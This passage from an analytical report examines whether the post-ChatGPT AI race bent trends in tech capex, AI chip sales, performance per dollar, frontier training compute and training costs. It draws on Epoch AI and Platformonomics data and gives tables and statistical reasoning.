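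This method removes much of the advantage of extra parameters, but a short series still provides little data. The forecasts overlap, and one unusual AI model can change which curve wins. Epoch AI therefore repeated each comparison with individual observations, or short blocks of them, left out. It treated a curve as one of the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate, not a formal test. A hinge also gains no advantage from a bend that hasn't happened yet, so only a few forecasts can provide evidence of a recent bend.

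More frequent releases cause a separate problem because they can raise the recorded score even when underlying progress has not changed. Suppose the best model a company could release improves by a steady 12 points a year. If the company releases one model a year and the analyst carries the latest record forward each day, the recorded score is on average 6 points behind. With a release every three months, the average gap is 1.5 points. Moving from yearly to quarterly releases would therefore raise the daily record by 4.5 points on average.

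Daily interpolation corrects for this by joining consecutive records with straight lines and reading off a value for every day. In the example, the yearly and quarterly releases lie on the same 12-point line, so the false rise disappears. Epoch AI used interpolation in one of the four ways it prepared its data, and reports that its broad conclusions were the same in all four. It also used daily values to calculate prediction errors, so that months with many releases did not carry more weight than months with few.

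Interpolation doesn't correct for the number of entrants, because a record that is higher through luck stays higher when a line connects it to the next record. It also adds no information. If four years of daily values, or 1,461 points, come from only 17 models, an analyst who treats each day as a separate observation will calculate standard errors that are far too small.

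## Capital spending and the computing power it bought

Technology companies spend far more on data centres and chips than they did in 2022. The usual measure is capital expenditure, or capex. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle dominate capex in AI. Together they spent $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Epoch AI calculates that their quarterly capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%.

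That growth rate alone cannot show a bend, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2022. Charles Fitzgerald's reviews on the blog Platformonomics go back further, covering the big cloud companies' capex for every year since 2016. He includes finance leases, under which a company gets its servers at once and pays for them over several years.

### Before and after 2022

The table combines figures from several of these Platformonomics reviews, from *Follow the CAPEX* (2017) to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2016 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft and the 2021 figure for Meta are calculated from the following year's spending and growth rate.

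| Capex, $ billion | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12.4 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 |
| Alphabet | 10.2 | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 |
| Microsoft | 10.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 |
| These three together | 32.8 | 124.2 | 127.4 | 127.2 | 212.0 | 344.2 |
| Alphabet and Microsoft only | 20.4 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 73.5 | 128.1 | 209.5 |
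| Meta | – | 19.2 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |

The three cloud companies' capital spending grew about 25% a year from 2016 to 2022 and 39% a year from 2022 to 2025. The growth rate before the race is the same if the calculation starts from RBC Capital's estimate of $26 billion for 2015, reported in Market Realist's *Why Oracle, Amazon, and Microsoft Are Investing in Data Centers* (2016).

The apparent bend depends on which year is used as the dividing line. With 2021 as the dividing line, capex grew 30% a year before and 29% a year after. Extending the 2016–2021 trend gives about $359 billion for 2025, slightly more than the companies spent. By this measure, total capex had only returned to its earlier trend after three years of the race.

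Amazon's total capex doesn't show what happened to its spending on data centres, mainly because it includes warehouses. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2022) quotes Amazon's finance chief as saying that just under 40% of capex was going into computing infrastructure. Just under 30% went into warehouses and just under 25% into transport. Amazon had expanded its delivery network enormously during the pandemic and then cut back, which also changed the total.

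Alphabet and Microsoft are a better test because they have no delivery networks. Their combined capex grew 20% a year from 2016 to 2021, and including 2022 doesn't change that rate. It then rose 23% in 2023, 74% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. At the old rate, they would have spent about $104 billion in 2025, but they spent twice that. This upward bend falls between late 2023 and 2025, when construction delays would lead us to expect one.

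One year of steep growth in capital spending would not have been enough to show an upward bend. Alphabet's capex rose by more than 85% in 2018, well before the race, and then fell for two years. Alphabet used to replace its servers every four years, but the upgrade that Fitzgerald expected in 2022 did not happen, so some of the later growth may be delayed server replacement. But this growth has lasted longer than the 2018 rise, and Microsoft's spending had no such cycle.

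A wider group of companies shows a similar change. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Capex Reached $22 billion in Q4 and is Still Growing Rapidly* (2018) reports that capex by large data-centre operators grew 19% in 2017, when it was just over 7% of their revenue. Synergy's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports that capex by the 20 companies Synergy tracks was 72% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Capex was under 9% of their revenue in 2021 but had passed 16% by the first half of 2025.

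### The pause of 2022 and 2023

Epoch AI's trend is steeper because it begins near the low point of a lull in spending. The three cloud companies increased their spending by only 2.5% in 2022 and not at all in 2023. From full-year 2022 to full-year 2025, spending by all five companies grew 40% a year, rather than 72%. The 40% rate is lower because it includes the time companies took to start building, while the 72% rate covers only the growth after that.

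They started at very different times. Microsoft, which hosted ChatGPT, raised its capex by 45% in 2023. Its capex had held steady at 13–14% of revenue in the years before, then jumped by four percentage points. From that jump, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) estimates that AI added about $9 billion to Microsoft's capex that year, or 22% of the total.

Alphabet raised its capex by only 2% in 2023, despite the code red. Over a third of the year's spending came in the last quarter, so the increase had probably just begun. Meta cut its capex by 12%. Capex for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), fell 10%, its first decline ever. Fitzgerald blames cost-cutting under a new chief executive, and also thinks Amazon got fewer H100s because it had fallen out with Nvidia. AWS then more than doubled its capex in 2024.

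Total capex in 2023 showed little sign of the race, but more of it was going to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on these chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth, in constant 2025 dollars. Companies could pay for this without raising total capex because Amazon was building fewer warehouses and Meta was spending less overall.

### Spending in 2026

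The five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that its trend had predicted $155.1 billion for the quarter, and that the same trend implies $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

The companies' plans are close to that trend. By July 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $175 billion and Meta $130–145 billion, according to the trade article *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026). The total is $720–745 billion without Oracle, though the companies don't all define capex in the same way. If Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft keep to these plans, they will spend about a quarter more than the 2016–2021 trend implies. 2026 would be the first year of the race in which their combined capex, including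 warehouses, was clearly above the 2016–2021 trend.

Some of this increase comes from higher equipment prices. Companies complained in early 2026 about the soaring cost of components, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) points out that a dollar may therefore buy less capacity than before.

The growth rate is also hard to sustain. The five companies' cash spending on property and equipment has been growing about 70% a year, but the cash they earn from operations has grown only 23%. Epoch AI projected that this spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, after which the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing capex. Analysts seem to expect a slowdown. The forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2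 trillion until 2030.

### The 2023 surge in chip sales

Chip sales changed much more abruptly than capex. Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports, and converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. These estimates are rough, with most of the 90% intervals for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spanning a factor of about two.

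The chip-by-chip estimates from Epoch AI give these totals for Nvidia, the largest supplier:

| Quarter | Computing power sold, in H100-equivalents | Growth over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | – |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | – |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8x |
| Q4 2024 | 1,240,000 | 2.8x |

This matches Epoch AI's finding for all suppliers of roughly 6x growth in 2023 and 2.5x a year since. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted a single line to the whole period from 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year (90% interval: 2.7x to 4.1x). That figure averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth before and after it.

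The surge looks like a one-time jump in the level of sales. Sales ended 2023 2.4 times as high as they would have been at the later growth rate of 2.5x a year, which put chip supply about eleven months ahead. But this calculation starts at the end of 2022, after at least half a year in which Nvidia's sales hardly grew. During that time, companies were buying fewer A100s and Nvidia had only begun to ship the H100. Measured from the second quarter of 2022, sales grew 6.3x in eighteen months, compared with 4.0x at the later rate, which reduces the gain to about six months. Some of the surge was therefore a recovery from a gap between two generations of chips, and that recovery would have happened without ChatGPT.

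A similar gap may be affecting the latest figures. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, and had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Computing power from Google's chips was growing faster at the time. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

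### What a dollar of chips bought

Epoch AI published quarterly figures for chip spending and performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 types of chip. The yearly spending below is the sum of the quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars. The growth in computing power is the growth in spending multiplied by the gain in performance per dollar.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
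|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 23% | 3.8x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6x | 91% | 3.1x |

Growth in spending slowed sharply in 2025, but growth in computing power slowed only a little. On a log scale, higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in computing power in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The rest came from getting more computing power per dollar.

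The yearly growth factors are higher than Epoch AI's 2.5x partly because they compare whole years. Sales rose so steeply during 2023 that the year's quarterly average was far below the final quarter, which makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was. In the same data, growth between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025 was about 2.9x a year. The 2.5x figure was published in October 2026, so the remaining difference probably comes from slower growth in 2026.

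Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the middle of 2024, even though customers were switching to a much more powerful chip. An H100 has 3.2 times the rated computing power of an A100, but in 2023 it cost about $30,000, while an A100 cost $12,000. Buyers therefore got only about 27% more computing power per dollar. Most of the money spent on chips went to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin.

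Buyers accepted this partly because H100s were scarce. The chips took months to arrive, and Microsoft warned investors that its data centres depended on the availability of GPUs. The shortage gave Nvidia little reason to lower the H100's price, which Epoch AI estimates fell only to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If the race caused the shortage, some of the money it attracted went to Nvidia's profits rather than to more computing power.

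The two main chips of the next generation, Blackwell, accounted for 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later. At its 2025 price, the better of the two offered 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100.

Google's and Amazon's own chips look even cheaper. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's computing power per dollar, but this overstates the TPU's advantage because its price is what Google pays its suppliers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit.

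From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It is doubtful that this is faster than before the race. After inflation, Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. Two chips are weak evidence for a trend, though, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a lower historical rate of about 30%.

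Epoch AI has no sales data from before 2022, but these rates allow a rough estimate of how fast the computing power of AI chips was growing then. If companies had spent a constant share of capex on AI chips, capex growth of 20–30% and performance gains of 30–49% would have increased computing power 1.6x to 1.9x a year, well below 2.5x. But AI chips were probably already taking a growing share of budgets. If spending on them was rising 70–90% a year, computing power was already growing about 2.5x a year. A small, new market could easily have grown that fast. The evidence for a lasting bend is therefore much stronger for capex than for chip sales, which may have jumped in 2023 and then returned to their earlier growth rate.

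### From capex to running chips

Most capex goes to things other than AI chips, such as land, buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers. In 2023, worldwide spending on AI chips equaled about 25% of the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The ratio rose to 48% in 2024 and was 47% in 2025. The four companies spent a smaller share of their own capex on AI chips, since many of the chips went to other buyers. The jump in 2024 again shows that AI spending was growing much faster than total capex.

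Capex also excludes some AI spending. Microsoft pays billions of dollars to rent chips from companies such as CoreWeave and, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), records this rent as an operating cost. Meta owns only 20% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana and has kept it off its balance sheet. Growth in capex may therefore understate growth in AI investment.

A chip also provides no computing power until someone installs it. Suppliers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install its hardware, but it had cut this to a few weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia can also record a sale before the chip reaches a data centre, such as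 when it sells to a server maker. The delay matters because sales are growing so quickly that recent chips make up much of the total.

### How much of it frontier developers use

The companies that build the largest models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but they rent out much of what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and mostly rent what they use.

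OpenAI says the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI therefore had 10–15% of the computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000–700,000. Together, the three companies had about 20–30% of the world total.

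Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they use the same kinds of chips for other work. About half of Google's machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a great deal to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's first guess is that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together had about 15% of the world total. It describes all these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

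The surge in chip sales could be much larger than its effect on frontier models, because many of the chips went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and other uses. But a developer's computing power can also grow faster than the chip supply if the developer takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

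OpenAI and Anthropic can't expand their computing power faster than the world total indefinitely. If they have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their amount each year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five. From then on, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

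## Training compute of the largest models

The extra money and chips could make frontier models larger only if developers used them for bigger training runs. Developers rarely publish how much compute a run used, so most points on the trend line are outside estimates. Errors in these estimates can hide a bend or make one appear where there is none.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods behind the main public database. The preferred one is to count operations. A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

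training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so training it took about 10¹² FLOP per token. Its total of 3.1×10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 300 billion tokens. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

If the developer hasn't disclosed these numbers, Epoch AI can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

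Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. The inputs for GPT-4 come from a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, so at 30–50% utilisation GPT-4 took between 1.8×10²⁵ and 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1×10²⁵. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) got a similar range, 1.4×10²⁵ to 4.1×10²⁵, by calculating how many hours of A100 time OpenAI could have rented with the $100 million it claims to have spent.

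When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. If a company finds a better training method, its model scores higher with the same compute, so the estimate will be too high and could be mistaken for an upward bend in the trend. Epoch AI limits this problem by comparing models built with similarly efficient methods.

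Epoch AI also grades its estimates by confidence. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. Independent errors largely cancel out in a trend fitted to hundreds of models, but not in a comparison of two record-holding models.

### The main before-and-after test

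In 2024 Epoch AI repeated its 2022 study of training compute with 333 estimates instead of 98. It covered notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best on a recognised benchmark. Their training compute grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. From February 2022, when the earlier study came out, it grew 4.4x a year, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is too wide to show whether growth sped up.

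Epoch AI's data also end just before the first models trained in data centres approved in early 2023 could have come out, so the data mostly show what developers did with chips they already had or could buy quickly.

In September 2025, a later version of the database, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, put growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year, which is still inside the earlier interval. Faster growth among the newest models could have raised the long-run average, but corrections to older entries could have done so just as easily.

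Epoch AI also tracked the largest models of individual companies up to May 2024. Their training compute grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. Google is the most interesting case because its managers declared a code red a year before it announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI checked whether Google's compute growth sped up with Gemini Ultra and found no decisive evidence that it had. Some fits showed faster growth and others slower, depending on the details.

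### Slowdowns before the race

The study also used a computer search to look for breaks. The results below compare each broken line with a straight one using BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. The first row for the largest models leaves out the two AlphaGo systems.

| Models | Type of break | Best date | Growth afterwards | BIC compared with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | Change of slope | December 2018 | 5.6x | 6 points worse |
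| Ten largest of any kind | Change of slope | January 2018 | 4.2x | 21 points better |
| Notable language models | Change of slope | September 2019 | 6.5x | 10 points worse |
| Notable language models | Jump and change of slope | November 2022 | 71x | 12 points worse |
| Ten largest language models | Change of slope | June 2020 | 5.0x | 15 points better |

Only two of these breaks fit the data better than a straight line, and both are slowdowns from before the race. The 90% interval for the date of the first is October 2016 to August 2019. For the second, in language models, it is April 2019 to December 2021, around the time language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

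Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the estimated date of the slowdown and the growth rates depend on the models included and the type of trend break assumed.

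People had noticed the slowdown before ChatGPT. According to the blog post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a model would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on the 2015–2018 trend. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, used 68 times GPT-3's compute.

Lohn found the slowdown again in late 2023, using Epoch AI's data but selecting models differently. He kept every model with at least 10% of the previous record-holder's compute. The broken line scored 32 BIC points better than the straight one, and by AIC he put the odds in favour of the straight line at one in fifty million. He also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's releases. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days later, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after that. If each generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, growth fell from about 29x a year between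 GPT-2 and GPT-3 to 5.4x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Lohn thought diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more. The spending of 2024 and 2025 proved him wrong about that, but his statistical result agrees with Epoch AI's. That result also affects the choice of baseline. Growth of 6x a year after 2022 would look like a return to normal compared with the 2010s, but like an upward bend compared with the years just before the race, when the training compute of the largest models grew 4x to 5x a year.

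### The break at November 2022

One row of the table appears to support the race hypothesis. When Epoch AI allowed both a jump and a change of slope in the trend for notable language models, the best breakpoint was the month of ChatGPT's release, after which training compute grew 71x a year.

The compute used to train the largest models can't have grown at that rate. It would have increased 600-fold in the eighteen months to May 2024, but Gemini Ultra used only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. The sample includes many smaller models, and the fitted line probably drops at the breakpoint and then climbs steeply back through the old trend. There are few models after the break, so scatter among them can produce a slope this steep.

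The 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 3.9x to 9,773x a year, and the interval for the date of the break runs from January 2018 to November 2023, nearly the whole period. The broken line also predicts held-out models worse than the straight line, with an average squared error of 3.22 against 2.96. Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times and preferred the broken line in only 35% of the samples. Even the test that did not correct for searching many dates gave a p-value of 0.075.

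Epoch AI therefore kept the plain exponential. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish that growth stayed the same, because Epoch AI concluded only that the data are too noisy to support a more complicated trend line.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The projection at the start of this report extends GPT-3's training compute over the 2.8 years between its release and GPT-4's. Growth of 4x a year multiplies that compute by 4^2.8, or about 49, and growth of 5x a year multiplies it by about 91. GPT-4 actually used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is between the two projections.

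Epoch AI had estimated the 4x and 5x rates partly from models released after GPT-3, however, so this was not a real forecast. It also tried using only data from before GPT-3. Notable models had grown 3.2x a year until then and the ten largest 6.9x. Applied to GPT-3, those rates give these predictions:

| Model | At 3.2x a year | At 6.9x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8×10²⁴ | 7×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ |
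| Gemini Ultra | 2×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁵ |

Both models fall within the range, but the range is so wide that Gemini Ultra would still have counted as on trend if the race had led Google to make it five times larger. The 6.9x rate is a more telling comparison because it is the rate for frontier models. Both models fall well below the level it predicts, as expected given the 2018 slowdown.

### The records since GPT-3

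Training compute grew about 4.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before the race began. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute in 2.3 years, or 3.9x a year.

On these figures, the record grew slightly more slowly during the race than before it. But GPT-4 ends the first period and starts the second, so any error in its estimate raises one growth rate and lowers the other. We therefore can't tell from two records whether growth sped up or slowed down. At the bottom of Lohn's range for GPT-4, growth rises from about 4x to 4.6x a year, while at the top it falls from 5.7x to about 3x.

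Fitting the trend to more models gives a steadier estimate. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the training compute of the largest language models grew 5.0x a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported the same rate for the whole period since 2020, this time using the five largest models at any time, with a narrower interval of 4x to 6x. The later estimate is better evidence against a large bend because its data include much of the period when new data centres should have started to affect training compute.

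There could still be a smaller bend. If compute grew 4.5x a year from 2020 to mid-2024 and 6x a year from then until the end of 2025, the average would be 4.8x a year. A single trend line would fit that growth quite well, and Epoch AI's published rate doesn't separate the two periods.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or switching to faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed among the ten largest models since 2018:

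| Source of growth | Growth a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69x | About 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | About a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | Just over a quarter |

Together, these multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the total of about 4.2x, because Epoch AI didn't have every figure for every model. Utilisation also seems to have improved by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had data on it for only 22 models.

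Total compute could stay on a straight trend line even if this mix changed. The race gave companies money to buy more chips but less time to use them. Suppose the number of chips in a run began to grow 2.6x a year while runs stopped getting longer. Total compute would then grow at the same rate as before, because the two earlier growth rates, 1.69x and 1.53x, also multiply to about 2.6x.

There is little sign that this happened on that scale. According to Epoch AI, training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, only slightly less than the 1.53x in the table. But neither analysis measures the mix separately before and after 2022.

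### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next large model after GPT-4 was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or growth of about 3.2x a year. GPT-5 followed in August and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first new GPT generation trained with less compute than the model before it.

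Extra pre-training still helped, although many people took this as a sign that larger models had stopped improving. The same essay tested whether they had, using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. Extending the relationship between compute and scores to GPT-4.5 predicts performance about equal to, or slightly below, what it achieved. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models than extra pre-training.

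Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to advances in post-training. Until recently, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models then made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance.

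OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, specialised training data and time. Epoch AI thinks competition ruled it out, because Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. If so, the race made GPT-5, one of the most important models of 2025, smaller than it would otherwise have been.

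Chips were also in short supply. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed roughly half of them for three months to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. It needed the same chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). By one estimate, inference alone used 44% of OpenAI's compute. Josh You also pointed out that increasing training compute 100-fold every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year. OpenAI's computing power has grown only about 4x a year.

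The best models and the largest models therefore became different groups. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. Even a threefold increase over that period is only about 1.6x a year. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform these leading models. A chart of the best-scoring models' compute would bend sharply downward after GPT-4, while a chart of the largest models' compute would show growth of 4x to 5x a year.

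The move to reinforcement learning may not hold training compute down for long. By one estimate, compute for this kind of post-training is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then make total training compute much larger. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

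### Compute outside the final run

Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The shares would probably be higher if measured in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

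Growth in a company's total compute could therefore speed up without a similar change in the compute used to train its models. If research compute grew 6x in a year while the share going to the final training run fell from 15% to 10%, the compute for that run would grow only 4x. Something like this probably happened with GPT-5. Its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

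Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending has been growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If they also got 49% more computing power per dollar each year, the average gain for spending on AI chips, their compute grew about 6x and 4.5x a year. These figures include inference and don't cover the period before the race, so they can't show a bend either. They do show that the budgets behind frontier models kept growing quickly while the training runs for many of the best models stayed small.

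The boundary of a final training run is also becoming less clear. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Counting only the smaller model's run understates the compute used to produce it, but including the large model's training would count some compute twice if the developer has released both models.

### What missing estimates could hide

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable models with new training runs in 2023 but had compute figures for only 44 of them. The count can't include models that companies never announce, and announced models often appear months after training.

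The gap is more serious for 2026 because it includes the leading models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026, but as of September the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Epoch AI reports that compute has risen 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that rise would take about 5.7 years, which suggests that the trend relies mainly on models released before the end of 2025. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 also remains untested, because it has published no figure for that model.

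The missing runs could change the result in either direction. The table shows how fast the record would have grown between GPT-4 and September 2026 for different sizes of the largest run:

| Largest run by September 2026 | Growth since GPT-4 | Compared with 4.5x a year before the race |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4 still the largest) | 2.5x a year | A marked slowdown |
| 1×10²⁷ FLOP | 3.0x a year | A slowdown |
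| 4×10²⁷ FLOP | 4.5x a year | No change |
| 1×10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8x a year | An upward bend |

The available hardware makes the last row unlikely. The largest known data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. Using all of it for 100 days at 40% utilisation would give about 5×10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to twice that in 8-bit. Models released by September would have had to use smaller sites or link several together. You had said in 2025 that he didn't expect another pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, though reinforcement learning could take a model's total above that sooner. An undisclosed run could plausibly have kept the record near its old trend, but bending it clearly upward would have required more computing power than any single site could easily supply.

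## What one training run costs

The trend in training costs could bend even if the trend in compute stayed straight, because chips don't always get cheaper at the same rate. As with compute, outside researchers have to estimate most costs, and their results depend on which expenses they include.

### Three ways of costing a run

The main study is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Their preferred method is amortised cost, which charges a run only for the value its hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. This gives two steps:

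value at the start = purchase cost × 0.72^(years since purchase)

cost of the run = value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 is the continuous rate equivalent to a 28% annual loss. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy. If OpenAI received the chips in August 2020, soon after the A100 came out, they would have been worth about $455 million when training began around May 2022. A 95-day run would then have used up about $38 million of that value, and electricity brings the total to roughly the study's estimate of $40 million.

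The cloud method multiplies the hours of chip time by the rental price under a three-year contract. It is simpler but gives costs about twice as high on average, because companies that own their chips or have private deals pay less than the public price. At that ratio, its estimate for GPT-4 would be about $80 million.

The third method adds experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. It needs much more information, so the study applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For GPT-4, the hardware cost rises from $40 million to $90 million. Staff pay, including shares in the company, makes up 29% to 49% of the total, depending on the model. These added costs could explain why OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4, about $100 million, is so much higher than $40 million.

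Gemini Ultra cost about $30 million by the amortised method, less than GPT-4, although it used more than twice as much compute. It cost less partly because Google's own chips, called TPUs, don't carry Nvidia's profit margin, and partly because the chips had lost more than half their value by the time Google trained the model. But Google doesn't sell TPUs, so their price is a guess. For the version the study used for Gemini Ultra, estimates ran from $2,200 per chip, based on manufacturing costs, to $12,100, based on the price of comparable Nvidia chips. The study used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

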